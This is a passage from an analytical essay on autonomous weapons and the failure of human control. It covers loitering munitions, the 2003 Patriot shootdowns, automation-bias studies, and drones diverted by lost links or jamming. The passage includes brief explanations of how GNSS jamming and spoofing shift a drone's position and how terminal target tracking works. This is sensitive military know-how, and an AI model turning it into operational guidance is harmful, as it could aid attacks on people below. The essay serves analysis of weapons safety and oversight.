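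A later American weapon is stronger evidence that such fears could stop a programme. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and attack anything that matched its stored target signatures. By comparison, a warship could be anywhere in a circle about 16 times that size after a half-hour Tomahawk flight. According to CNAS, tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A radio link could have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. This explanation for the cancellation is plausible but depends on CNAS alone, which cites the case as proof of the Pentagon's caution. Scharre records only that the programme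 was cancelled.

When Scharre asked McGrath what he most wanted in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy. The Navy has since moved in that direction. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, describes newer Tomahawks that crews can redirect in flight. The Navy has also been developing a new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, after having had one in the past. Its seeker is designed for moving ships, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it tells them apart, because Janes' *NAVAIR confirms contract with Raytheon for first MST seeker buy* reports that details of the seeker are classified.

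### Harpy waits for a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells Harpy as a weapon that needs no sighting of its target. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous and independent" and says that it searches for enemy radars, identifies them and attacks. Crews launch it from a canister on a truck or ship. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-type munitions with the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile as systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. But Harpy flies into enemy territory, while the Phalanx and the Patriot defend a place with their crews nearby.

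Scharre compares Harpy with the American HARM, a fast missile that also attacks radars. HARM has a range of over 90 km and flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot must know of a particular radar before firing. Harpy can stay in the air for about two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, and cover up to 500 km. Its crew chooses an area and a time period and lets the munition find any enemy radar that transmits there.

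Newer versions may search for much longer. IAI advertises "extended loitering capability" in its brochure, and Palladyne AI's vendor page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, lists missions of up to nine hours, including in places without satellite navigation. Scharre's figure of two and a half hours probably describes an earlier model. A commander has far more to foresee when planning for nine hours.

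Harpy's target profile is a radar signal. This is better evidence of a military target than a ship's echo, since civilian vehicles don't emit the signals of an air-defence radar, whereas many merchant ships look much like warships to a simple seeker. But armies that bought their air defences from the same country may use identical radars, so a match doesn't show which side is operating the radar. The signal also doesn't show who is near the antenna. If a crew parks its radar beside an apartment block, the signal could match the profile and the attack could still kill people whom an officer watching a camera would have seen.

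Scharre classes Harpy as a weapon that no one can stop after launch. IAI's product page does not mention a recall command or explain what the munition does if it never detects a radar. Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so a commander cannot assume that it will return from an unsuccessful search. The danger to people below would depend on whether it crashes with a live warhead or explodes in the air.

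A Harpy that finds no target may still help the side that launched it. A radar crew who suspect that one is overhead can protect themselves by keeping their radar off, which lets attacking aircraft pass untracked. McGrath's complaint about waste is therefore weaker for Harpy than for the Tomahawk, which had to hit something to be worth its price, although Naval Gazing suggests that the threat of surprise attack might have worn on Soviet crews even if the Tomahawk seldom hit its target. Suppressing radar in this way depends on Harpy staying in the air for a long time, so the limits on time and area that the ICRC wants would reduce its military value as well as its risk.

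Harpy is still on sale. Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey among its buyers and cites reports that China has copied it. Buyers probably wanted Harpy when American officers were wary of the Tomahawk partly because its targets are more distinctive and it doesn't need a recent sighting. Its sales don't show that it is safe. In its brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but doesn't say how many were launched, how many hit their targets or whether any attacked the wrong target.

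### Harop keeps an operator

IAI also developed a successor, Harop, sometimes called Harpy 2. Its communications link lets an operator choose the target directly, whereas Harpy's crew makes its last decision at launch.

The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two approaches, with a seeker that can detect radar signals, as Harpy's does, and day and infrared cameras. IAI told Janes that operators can stop an attack at any stage (*IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*). IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists a "man in the loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage, along with the ability to abort and attack again. In the example of the radar beside the apartment block, an operator could see the building and wait for the radar to move, or send the munition after another radar.

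According to the same brochure, the Mini Harpy can search for and attack targets automatically. As with Anduril's Altius drone, the hardware alone doesn't show whether a person will approve each attack. Much depends on what the munition does if the link fails, as it does with more recent loitering drones. If it carries on alone, the operator is no longer a safeguard in the conditions for which militaries want autonomy.

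Harop's link also doesn't improve the search itself. The munition may still find the wrong radar or fail to find the right one.

### How time, area and a shared fault change the risk

An invented example shows how much the limits set before launch can achieve. None of its numbers describe the Tomahawk, Harpy or any other real weapon. A missile searches an area for two hours. On average, four objects an hour that look something like its target enter the area, and the missile wrongly accepts each with probability 0.02. If objects enter at a rate $k$ per hour, $p$ is the chance of wrongly accepting each one, and $T$ is the search time in hours, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

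$$P = 1 - e^{-kpT}$$

The exponent is the expected number of wrong acceptances, here 4 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.16. The chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.16}$, or about 15%, even though the missile classifies 98% of these objects correctly. Halving the search time reduces the chance to about 8%, as does halving the area if that also halves the number of objects that enter.

The formula assumes that objects arrive independently at a constant average rate and that none are in the area at the start. It also assumes that the missile examines each object once, judges each one independently and searches for the full two hours, and that no operator can stop it. Objects already in the area would add to the risk, while finding the real target early would reduce it. For a moving target such as a warship, old information is worse than a long search, because the area the target could be in grows with the square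 of the time since the sighting.

Suppose that a software fault raises the chance of wrongly accepting an object from 0.02 to 0.2. The expected number of wrong acceptances rises to 1.6, and the chance of at least one rises to about 80%. Halving the search time lowers that chance only to 55%. To get back to the original 15%, the commander would have to limit the search to 12 minutes, which might make the missile useless.

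A missile that mistakenly accepts a merchant ship as a target is still within its parameters if the ship matches the target profile, but not if faulty software made it accept a ship that doesn't match. A smaller search only gives such a fault fewer chances to do harm.

Because the fault is in the software, every missile of that type has it. Suppose a navy launches ten of them into ten separate areas with the same traffic in each. Without the fault, about one or two missiles would wrongly accept a target on average, and the chance that all ten would is about one in 200 million. With the fault, the average is eight, and the chance that all ten would is about one in ten.

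Commanders would not know in advance whether the missiles had the fault. If they thought there was a 1% chance that they did, their estimate of the risk from a single missile would rise only from 14.8% to 15.4%, but the chance of all ten going wrong would rise to about one in a thousand. Someone who looked only at the average risk per missile would miss almost all of the danger from a shared fault.

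Testing can find some of these faults. If testers showed a faulty missile 20 of these similar-looking objects, it would wrongly accept at least one about 99% of the time. A working missile would also accept at least one about a third of the time, so testers would need more trials to tell the two apart. They might still miss a fault that appeared only in weather they hadn't tested, or one introduced by a later software update.

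A link lets the crew recall the other nine missiles if they learn in time that the first has hit a merchant ship. Without a link, they could launch the missiles one at a time and wait to learn what each had hit, but they would lose the advantage of a massed attack and give the enemy time to move.

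## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A commander can lose control of a weapon even when its crew is close by and able to stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a crewed control station. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, which puts a person in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the person is only on the loop. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains these modes and their history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). According to the Defense Science Board (2005),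 a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The three incidents

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado fighter-bomber returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died instantly. This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Sources date the shootdown to either 22 or 23 March because it was already 23 March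 in Kuwait but still 22 March in London.

The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not name the battery's operating mode. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew failed to stop the launch, whereas in semi-automatic mode someone must have approved it.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter at the battery, who recalled that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. The Defense Science Board's public summary omits how the Patriot classified the F-16, which mode the battery was in, and how much time was available.

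On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one battery had reported the plane as an Iraqi missile and that the command centre had accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery reached the same conclusion. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone involved more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

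Hawley gives a different account, in which commanders had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident so that they could take a second look before the system fired. The radar then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer intended only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

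According to Central Command, someone decided to shoot at what they thought was a missile, but according to Hawley, nobody made that decision at the moment of launch. Hawley led the Army laboratory's study of the shootdowns, and he explains how a false track led to a launch, which the released summary did not. But he was writing 14 years later, in what he calls a mostly personal story. The accounts also seem to disagree about blame. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if a later review rejected the recommendation.

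### Two kinds of misclassification

The Tornado's descent matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, but the British board thought the engineers should have based them on the threat from Iraq. *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic article on software and military accidents, cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training. This was an error within parameters, because the Tornado matched the target profile and the crew followed their rules.

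The F/A-18 incident is harder to classify. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If Hawley is right, a battery set to attack ballistic missiles destroyed an aircraft because this interference had corrupted its data. That is closer to a departure from parameters, even though the ghost track met the criteria for launch.

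It also means that the agreement between two batteries and a command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their errors may not have been independent. If the same interference affected both radars, they made the same error for the same reason. The command centre had no separate observation if it was relying on the batteries' reports.

### An aircraft that could not identify itself

Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded queries from friendly forces. The Patriot treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

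The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the British board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without a working transponder, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the fault.

The Patriot battery could send encrypted identification queries, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the lack of equipment might explain the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also had a narrower picture of the airspace, and the board judged that a better one would have made them more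 likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The board calls working this way "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets.

Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. The British explanation is more convincing, because planners should expect some transponders to fail. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

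### Few missiles among thousands of friendly flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose that each friendly flight has a chance $f$ of triggering a false missile alarm, that there are $F$ such flights, and that each of $M$ enemy missiles triggers a correct alarm. The share of alarms that come from friendly aircraft is

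$$\frac{fF}{fF + M}$$

If the false-alarm rate per flight, $f$, were one in a thousand (an invented figure), 41,000 flights would produce 41 false alarms on average. With nine real missiles, 82% of the alarms would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, about 4% would be false. A crew could therefore be right to trust the software in the second war but not in the first.

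The Defense Science Board also concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of these 11 engagements were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25% because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.

### Crews trained to trust the system

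The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado was "newly trained", according to FlightGlobal. The British board found that the crew had been fully trained, but mostly on generic threats, not on the threat from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

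Hawley traces this training to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. The Patriot's airspace was far more crowded. But crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army became convinced that it worked. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

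He considers overreliance on automation a major cause of the shootdowns, but this doesn't prove that the crews suffered from automation bias. A crew that accepts the system's output because the Army trained it to is following instructions. Crews would behave the same way in either case, so an investigator cannot easily tell the two apart afterwards. The difference matters because better instructions would fix a training problem but might not remove a general human tendency.

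### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) separated the two in a laboratory experiment. They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and the others without one. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. Some also followed wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted. The participants were not pilots, but the comparison shows that an aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses.

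Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to the Patriot crews' in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could then change it, some after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

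This pattern fits Hawley's complaint that the Army trained crews well enough to operate the Patriot but not well enough to question it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI and did not assign it at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Ordinary adults answering a survey also differ from soldiers who have drilled on one system for months.

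Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested students and then a larger group online. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, had to remember which was which, and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately difficult, and people who are unsure have some reason to take advice. Participants also had no way to learn that the robot's advice was random.

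None of these experiments can show how often a Patriot crew would defer to its system. The participants weren't in danger, whereas the crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. Fear might make people defer more, while responsibility for real lives might make them check more carefully. Participants also tend to face many decisions within an hour, while a Patriot crew may wait days for one. Most participants work alone, without a commander's orders or a neighbouring battery's report to sway them.

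Policy arguments sometimes go further than this evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that oversight by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions." The experiments support a weaker claim, that people with an automated aid often check too little. The 2003 shootdowns show that this can happen in war, but they don't show how often crews correctly overruled the system.

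### Why a crew may be unable to use its authority

To stop a mistaken launch, an operator must notice the track, doubt its classification, find evidence against it and give an effective command, all before the interceptor hits. Each step can fail even though the operator has full authority.

The first difficulty for operators is paying attention. The Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a system that almost never needs them. They also lose track of what is happening around them, and catching up can take most of that minute.

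Even an attentive operator needs a reason to disagree with the system. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol on their radar display, but it showed only the Patriot's own classification, not independent evidence that the aircraft was a missile. A flight schedule, another radar or a call to headquarters might have given them reason to doubt it, but they had poor communications. *Machine Failing* therefore doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. This is probably right for the Tornado, at least for a crew with the same information and equipment, although a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited a few more seconds.

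Another problem in the F/A-18 incident was that the officer apparently did not know, or forgot, that the order "ready" would allow an automatic launch. It sounded like a preparation. Hawley says that automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The system would launch if they did nothing, whereas in semi-automatic mode it would not have launched unless an operator acted, even if that operator was confused or distracted.

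Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds similar problems across air-defence systems, which 89 states operate. Operators may know too little about the situation or misunderstand a complex system, and they often have only seconds to decide. She concludes that the way states design and use these weapons has led them to accept a smaller human role, even though a person remains in or on the loop.

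More time would help only if operators can use it to learn something. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defensive systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had about four minutes before it shot down an Iranian airliner, and *Machine Failing* attributes much of the error to confusing displays. A five-second rule would prevent the fastest machines from leaving people no time to decide, but it would not give operators evidence that the screen is wrong.

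To intervene effectively, the crew needs information that doesn't depend on the system's own classification, and time to consult it. The crew also needs to know which mode the weapon is in and what each command will do. It needs practice at disagreeing with the system, and commanders who will accept that a crew sometimes holds fire when the threat is real. Hawley came to believe that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect a fully automated one. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate, and he suspects that people may be unable to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

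### Why air defence still needs automation

Engineers automated air defences because people were too slow. Bode traces this automation to the 1960s, when militaries doubted that existing systems could react to low-flying anti-ship missiles in time. The number of missiles matters as well as their speed. If a crew needs 20 seconds to check each track and 12 missiles arrive within a minute, it can check only three, and the other nine will get through unless the system engages them automatically.

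Despite his criticism of the Patriot, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack, and he warns that operators who distrust the system too much can also get people killed. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software caused the failure, not a slow crew, but the deaths show how much harm a single missed missile can do. By contrast, the Defense Science Board judged that in 2003 Patriots intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth. None of the nine killed anyone in the coalition.

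The need for speed justifies automatic fire when many missiles are arriving, but not leaving it on for weeks when most of the aircraft flying past are friendly. A commander could keep the system in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic when an attack begins. That requires warning of the attack and crews who know which mode they are in. Reserving automatic fire for ballistic missiles is not enough, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was already in an automatic mode meant only for them. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriots fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time.

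### What the Army changed and what it left alone

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for them to get it. Hawley says the decision took the Patriot "out of the fight." The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

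The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions, updated the software and changed the displays. Instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that the Patriot can be wrong. The head of Britain's RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification system with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure. Both measures were inexpensive and would have addressed the Tornado's fault directly.

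The Army did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He and *Machine Failing* blame a development process in which engineers fix the requirements early and soldiers try the system only near the end, when changes cost too much. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

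Other air defence systems have also fired on friendly aircraft, even when a person made the decision to fire. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified two American F/A-18s and shot one down. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* adds that the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of its carrier group.

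## Drones that lost radio contact or navigation

The Patriot crews of 2003 sat close to their launchers and could have stopped them, but a drone's operators may be hundreds of kilometres away and can reach it only by radio. Most military drones depend on radio in two ways. A command link carries orders to the drone and video back. A separate receiver picks up signals from GPS or other navigation satellites, which the drone uses to work out where it is.

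An enemy can jam a drone's command link or its satellite navigation. Jamming the link gives militaries a reason to add autonomy, because a drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't need the link. But a drone flying alone still has to know where it is, and jamming the satellite signals can send it off course when nobody can correct it. Nothing suggests that the stray drones described below were selecting targets themselves, but autonomous weapons would rely on similar navigation equipment to stay within their area limits.

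### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at its Patuxent River base in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The software should then have flown the helicopter back to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew 23 miles (37 km) north-west instead and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

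The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter abandoned the routine and kept flying. The routine might have worked if the command had arrived a little earlier or later. The operators had done nothing wrong by sending the command, and a fault caused the helicopter to exceed its limits.

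Testers struggle to find faults that appear only when two events coincide. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault appears only if a command arrives in the last tenth of a second before the lost-link routine starts, and that operators send one command every ten seconds. About one lost link in a hundred would trigger the fault, and testers would have to cut the link about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by August 2010.

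The Navy restricted the helicopter's flights and wrote a software fix. The second ground station had ended this flight safely, but it would have helped little if an enemy had been jamming the link. The Register describes a worse case over Afghanistan, where an American MQ-9 Reaper also failed to follow its safety procedure and its operators could not regain control. A crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

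### The Tu-141 in Zagreb

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a Soviet-built Tu-141 drone crashed in a park in Zagreb. It had flown for almost an hour over Romania, Hungary and Croatia, all NATO members, and none of them had responded, according to RFE/RL. It damaged parked cars near a student dormitory but injured nobody. The Tu-141 is a reconnaissance drone, but this one carried an aerial bomb, and the explosion left a crater 5.5 metres wide.

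Croatian investigators found that the drone's automatic landing had failed. N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022) reports that the drone released its main parachute, but the parachute was not fully connected, so the drone fell freely with its engine off. The chief air force investigator said that the landing system is triggered by the remaining fuel, the distance flown and other settings. Such a system keeps a drone from flying until it runs out of fuel, but none of the conditions he listed depends on what is below the drone. Even with a working parachute, the drone would have come down in a city carrying a bomb.

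The finding explains the crash but not why the drone was over Zagreb. The investigators could not read the damaged flight recorder, and neither they nor the county prosecutor would say whether the city was the target. The investigators also had not conclusively determined who launched the drone. Moscow and Kyiv both denied launching it, although Euronews (2022) mentions indications that it came from Ukrainian territory. Jennings (2022), writing for Janes, adds that Russia no longer operates the Tu-141 and that the drone's published range of 1,000 km is too short for a launch from Russia. If a Ukrainian crew aimed it at Russian forces, it flew roughly the opposite way, which is hard to explain by wind or a small navigation error. But the planned route is unknown, so nobody can be certain that the drone left it, or say how far it strayed.

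### How jamming moves a drone

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports* describes jamming and spoofing, two ways to interfere with this. Jamming drowns out the signals with a stronger one in the same frequency range, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing sends imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Russia often uses both in the Baltic region.

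A jammed drone can drift with the wind, as the brigade's munition did. If a crosswind of speed $w$ blows for a time $t$ and the software doesn't account for it, the drone ends up off course by

$$d = wt$$

A crosswind of 36 km/h, a stiff breeze, would carry a drone without navigation 36 km sideways in an hour. Some of the Russian targets that Ukraine attacked in 2026 were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, a heading error of three degrees would put a drone 52 km off course.

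Spoofing works differently because the drone's autopilot corrects for an error that doesn't exist. It steers until the calculated position matches the destination. If $g$ is the destination and the false signals shift the calculated position by $e$, the drone actually arrives at

$$x = g - e$$

Signals that place the drone 40 km too far east will therefore bring it down 40 km west of its target.

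Software can usually recognise jamming because the signal disappears, and could then end the mission. Spoofing is harder to recognise because the receiver still seems to work. A drone can check its position in other ways. DroneXL's *Fourth Ukrainian drone found in Finland* (2026) describes a long-range Ukrainian drone that combines satellite navigation with inertial guidance, which tracks the drone's own movements, and terrain matching, which compares the ground below with stored data. Terrain matching doesn't need a radio signal, but it is of little use over open water such as the Gulf of Finland, where Ukraine has been attacking Russian ports.

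### Strays into NATO countries

Finland has published the clearest finding. Three Ukrainian military drones came down in the south-east of the country in March 2026, and a fourth in April. All four carried explosives, but nobody was hurt. In September, the police and border guard concluded that Ukraine had not aimed the drones at Finland, and that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather had thrown them off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). The prosecutor found no grounds for criminal charges and closed the cases.

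The agencies' explanation is consistent with drones losing their satellite signal and drifting with the wind. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), a notice from the Finnish communications regulator Traficom, separately reported round-the-clock interference to aircraft navigation in southern and central Finland that spring. Lehto gives no distance from the planned routes and mentions no safeguard that should have brought the drones down earlier. Police first identified the drone found near Kouvola as an AN-196, a long-range strike drone. According to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026), investigators later concluded that the March drones were cheap decoys, each carrying a few kilograms of explosive. Ukraine sends decoys to use up Russian missiles. Builders have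 little reason to pay for good backup navigation in a drone meant to be shot down, so decoys may be especially likely to stray.

In August 2025, a drone exploded in a field near Tartu, Estonia, about 75 km from the Russian border. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service said Russian jamming could have diverted a Ukrainian drone there, according to Kyiv Post. His service later examined the wreckage, the explosive residue and the drone's course. It concluded that the drone was probably Ukrainian but could not determine whose actions had brought it to Estonia, ComplexDiscovery reports, and prosecutors closed the case. Because the investigation did not confirm the jamming explanation, officials' first explanations of more recent stray drones also deserve caution.

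On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone crossed from Russia into Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station. The plant kept running and nobody was hurt. Auvere is less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). An Estonian general told ERR News (*EDF commander*) that the drone had most likely hit the chimney by chance. Air defences had no time to shoot it down because it took only a couple of minutes to fly the couple of kilometres from the border. Ukraine had not warned Estonia of the attack.

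Another drone exploded in Latvia that night, about ten minutes after radar detected it. A third had crashed in Lithuania two days earlier after flying over Belarus. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause in all three countries.

The political damage was sometimes greater than the physical damage. On 7 May, a stray drone hit an empty fuel depot in eastern Latvia. The defence minister resigned, followed by the prime minister. On 19 May, a drone entered Estonia from Russia at about noon, and a Romanian F-16 on a NATO training flight shot it down at 12:14. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* reports heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time and says the drone was visually identified before the jet fired.

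Two Russian Gerbera drones entered Lithuania in July 2025, but the cause is disputed. Searchers found the second more than 100 km from the Belarusian border. Lithuania's military says that Ukrainian electronic warfare probably diverted both. Unnamed sources told the news site Delfi that Russia had sent one on purpose to test air defences (LRT, 2025). Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) says in *Intensified Russia's UAV attacks against Ukraine have led to an increase* that the second drone carried an explosive charge and navigation equipment with extra resistance to electronic warfare. If the drone strayed, that equipment failed to prevent it, but the equipment also makes an accident somewhat less likely, so this case is weak evidence about straying.

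### Whether Russia steered the drones

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately diverts Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Its foreign minister said in May 2026 that investigations had "proved" this, according to Rushton's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*. The published findings don't establish this. Finland blamed jamming and weather, and Estonia could not say whose actions had diverted the drone near Tartu.

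To steer a drone to a chosen country, Russian operators would need to spoof its navigation, not just jam it, and to know roughly where it was and where it was heading. Estonia reported spoofing on 19 May, but Russia would also use spoofing to protect its ports. Ust-Luga is close to Estonia and Primorsk is close to Finland, so some drones that miss those ports will land in those countries even if nobody intends it. Recorded signals or flight logs could help establish intent if they showed that the false positions consistently pushed drones towards the border.

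The danger to the country below is the same either way, but it would change if the drones could search for targets. A drone programmed to attack any large fuel tank could have found one in Latvia and dived at it. If it instead had to match an image of one particular terminal in Primorsk, it would have found no match in Latvia, and its next action would have depended on its rule for a failed search.

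### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked retreating forces there in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can use image recognition to select human targets. The panel said that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

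The panel described what the weapon could do, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in any particular attack. Sheehan (2025), in *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, calls Libya one of the first cases of autonomous targeting in combat, but also reports that the evidence was insufficient to say for certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone. Her second statement is safer, because an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, and the wreckage would look much the same either way. Investigators would need the drone's records or testimony from its crew to tell the difference. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

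### How a drone finishes an attack after the link fails

In Ukraine, the more common form of autonomy is much narrower. Small attack drones often lose their link in the last part of the flight, when they come close to enemy jammers or drop behind a hill or building that blocks the signal. "Last mile" guidance lets them finish the attack. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen.
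2. Software records what the marked part of the image looks like and finds it again in each new frame, steering the drone to keep it in view.
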